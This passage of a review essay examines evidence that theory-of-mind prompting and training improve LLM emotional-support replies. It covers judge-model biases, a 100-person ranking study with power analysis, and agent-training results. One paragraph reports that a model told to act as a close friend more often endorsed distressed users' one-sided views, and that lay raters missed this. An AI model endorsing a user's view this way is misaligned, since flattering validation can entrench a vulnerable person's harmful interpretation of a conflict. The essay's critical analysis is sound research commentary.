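Gong and colleagues don't say who or what gave the scores, only that their metrics follow *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025). *MentalChat16K* used two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, as judges, so Gong and colleagues probably used a language model too.

The choice of judge can change a model's score by more than the gains in the table. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on counselling interviews. Its average score over the seven qualities then fell by 0.52 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but rose by 0.07 with Gemini Pro. Four human raters also preferred the fine-tuned version. GPT-4 Turbo tended to give higher scores to models trained on text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another OpenAI model, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it scores text higher when the style is like its own.

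A judge may also favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this by expanding answers in a way that should not appeal to a judge assessing only quality. Three models still preferred the expanded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a bias towards longer responses of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in people.

The FaR prompt instructs the model to anticipate follow-up questions and add examples and clarifications, which probably makes its answers longer. It also calls for a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone". The judge's criteria reward comprehensive and encouraging answers, so they partly overlap with the prompt's instructions. Xu and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, but this may not remove a bias toward longer answers, and Gong and colleagues don't report how long the replies were. A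 useful control would be a prompt that calls for thorough, supportive answers without mentioning the user's thoughts. If it raised the scores as much, theory of mind would not be needed to explain the gains.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that language models were generally reliable judges of the qualities on which experts agreed with each other, and much more reliable than crowdworkers. But agreeing with experts doesn't mean a model can predict how the person in the conversation feels. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers rated the empathy of chatbots in their own conversations, and a language model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ratings. A single poor reply also substantially lowered a user's rating of the whole conversation, so slightly improving the average reply may do little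 for someone who still receives a bad one.

### A hundred people rank the replies

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people online and assigned 50 to each model family. Participants chose a topic they could relate to, such as a breakup or poor sleep. In each of three rounds, they ranked unlabelled replies, one from each variant, shown in random order. Their favourite reply then became part of the conversation.

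| Variant | GPT-4o: average rank | GPT-4o: ranked first | Llama: average rank | Llama: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.53 | 21.9% | 3.09 | 19.2% |
| FaR | 2.48 | 29.1% | 2.97 | 23.8% |
| PT | 2.43 | 26.5% | 2.88 | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.56 | 22.5% | 2.98 | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | not tested | not tested | 3.08 | 11.3% |
| Expected with random ranking | 2.50 | 25% | 3.00 | 20% |

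The prompts have slightly better average ranks than the unmodified models, but the differences are tiny. Gong and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 if all variants have the same average rank and 1 if everyone gives the same order. With *n* participants and *k* variants, the Friedman test uses

χ² = *n*(*k* − 1)*W*.

For GPT-4o, *W* was 0.0152, so χ² = 50 × 3 × 0.0152 = 2.28, which gives a p-value of 0.52 with three degrees of freedom. For Llama, *W* was 0.00394, which gives a χ² of 0.79 and a p-value of 0.94. If everyone ranked the replies at random, *W* would average 1/50, or 0.02, so both values are below the average expected by chance.

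The largest deviation from an even split in the table is for Llama with reinforcement learning, which came first in 17 of 151 rankings when an even split would give about 30. However, the differences in first places across all five Llama variants are not significant at the 5% level (p of about 0.09), even if each ranking is treated as independent.

### Which preferences could the study have missed?

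Before the study, Gong and colleagues calculated that, for 80% power if the true *W* were 0.10, they would need 37 people for four variants and 30 for five. With 50 people per group, the study could reliably detect a *W* of about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Llama.

These values are easier to interpret as choices between two replies. Suppose people tend to prefer one of the four GPT-4o variants to each of the others and have no preference among the rest. A *W* of 0.07 then means that they choose the preferred variant over any other about 67% of the time. If they chose it 58% of the time, *W* would be about 0.015, and a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in five. Reliably detecting a preference this small would take about 240 people.

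The study therefore makes a strong, widely shared preference unlikely, but people could still have a modest one. It also compared single replies, not whole conversations, because all the variants continued from the same favourite reply. That left little chance of detecting benefits that build up over several turns.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too small for users to notice. A low *W* doesn't establish that, because *W* measures agreement among participants. It would also be near zero if all the participants noticed a difference but half liked it and half disliked it. The participants' comments suggest that this happened to some extent. Some wanted empathy before advice, while others found such replies too long and preferred a short to-do list.

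Other comments describe failures of theory of mind that none of the methods fixed. Participants complained that the models repeated advice they had already tried or offered solutions before finding out what was wrong. One wanted the model to "ask questions like a computer tech would".

A difference can also matter without affecting people's preferences, so a null result in a ranking study doesn't show that a change is harmless. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. When told to act as a close friend, the model more often endorsed the writer's view of events and did less to offer another perspective. When told to act as a therapist, it did the opposite. Ordinary raters found the two versions similarly helpful and desirable, and missed 40% of the endorsements that two clinically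 trained raters had both identified. Chi and colleagues worry that such endorsements could reinforce a distressed person's interpretation of a conflict.

### Agents trained to model the other speaker

Other researchers report clearer benefits in conversation. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained models to write down what each speaker believes, wants or feels before replying. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with only one blanket, and one wants to keep it while the other wants to share.

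To create the training data, a model generated several descriptions of the speakers' mental states and several replies for each. The researchers simulated up to four more turns and had Gemini score how well both speakers achieved their goals. They then fine-tuned the model on the mental states and replies that led to the best scores. The table shows average goal scores out of ten on 450 test conversations, as judged by GPT-5-mini.

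| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.25 | 7.26 | 6.11 |
| Prompt to write mental states first | 5.93 | 7.30 | 6.67 |
| Trained on replies only | 6.60 | 7.43 | 6.88 |
| Trained on mental states and replies | 6.84 | 7.67 | 7.48 |

The third row is a control that shows how much of the gain comes from training on successful replies alone. For Qwen2.5-3B, this training accounts for most of the gain. Adding mental states raises the score by another 0.24 points for each Qwen model and 0.60 for Llama.

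Hwang and colleagues report no significance test for these gains, but they do report that goal scores had an average standard deviation of 0.13 across three runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of √2 × 0.13 = 0.18, so the Qwen gains are about 1.3 standard errors and Llama's is about 3.3. Llama's gain is probably larger than the variation between runs, but this calculation leaves out differences between training runs and the choice of scenarios, which number only 90 across the 450 conversations.

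In these tests, both speakers were copies of the same model, so the trained model's partner had the same training. A human user would be more like an untrained partner. On a harder set of scenarios, training gave Qwen2.5-7B an advantage of 0.46 points over the mental-state prompt when it talked to itself. With untrained partners, the advantage in the two speakers' average goal score was 0.29 with the smallest partner and 0.03 with the two largest.

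The judges were also language models. Three other judges broadly agreed with GPT-5-mini, although two preferred the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on mental states. People checked whether GPT-5-mini's reasoning about 25 of the conversations was valid, but they didn't score the conversations.

These results are compatible with those of Gong and colleagues because the two studies used different methods. Hwang and colleagues' models write down mental states before replying, while Gong and colleagues told theirs to keep the analysis internal. Hwang and colleagues' training rewards replies that work later in the conversation, and Gong and colleagues' training used stories. The measures also differ, since an agent can get better at reaching a compromise over a blanket without getting better at comforting someone. Only Gong and colleagues had people talk to their models.

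### Newer studies

Studies from 2026 also report benefits, but most still rely on simulated users or model judges. Wang and colleagues, whose training on simulated users improved two models' scores on ToMi and BigToM, also found that three models followed a user's stated preferences 27 to 41 percentage points more often. These gains are far larger than those in Gong and colleagues' emotional-support tests, but remembering that someone dislikes long answers requires much less inference than working out what they feel. Wang and colleagues did not test the models with live users. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) used GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the critic in some tests, so a method could do well by suiting that one model.

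*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) compared agents with people in tasks that require sharing some information and keeping other information private. The best system, GPT-5 with theory-of-mind coaching, scored 0.62 out of 1, while people scored 0.84. The widest gap was in seeking information (0.32 against 0.78), which fits the complaint that chatbots give advice before asking questions. But the comparison included only 15 people and five scenarios, and GPT-5.2 judged the results.

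*MindTailor* (2026) did collect ratings from people seeking help. Its system uses a person's earlier posts to build a picture of their situation before offering support. Expert raters gave it the highest scores for empathy, personalization and understanding, and ranked it first overall. Help-seekers rated it and a rival system, MentalAgora, equally helpful, but gave MentalAgora the lowest score for empathy. MindTailor has facts about the user that the chatbots in Gong and colleagues' study lacked, so its advantage may come from knowing more about the person rather than reasoning better about what they think.
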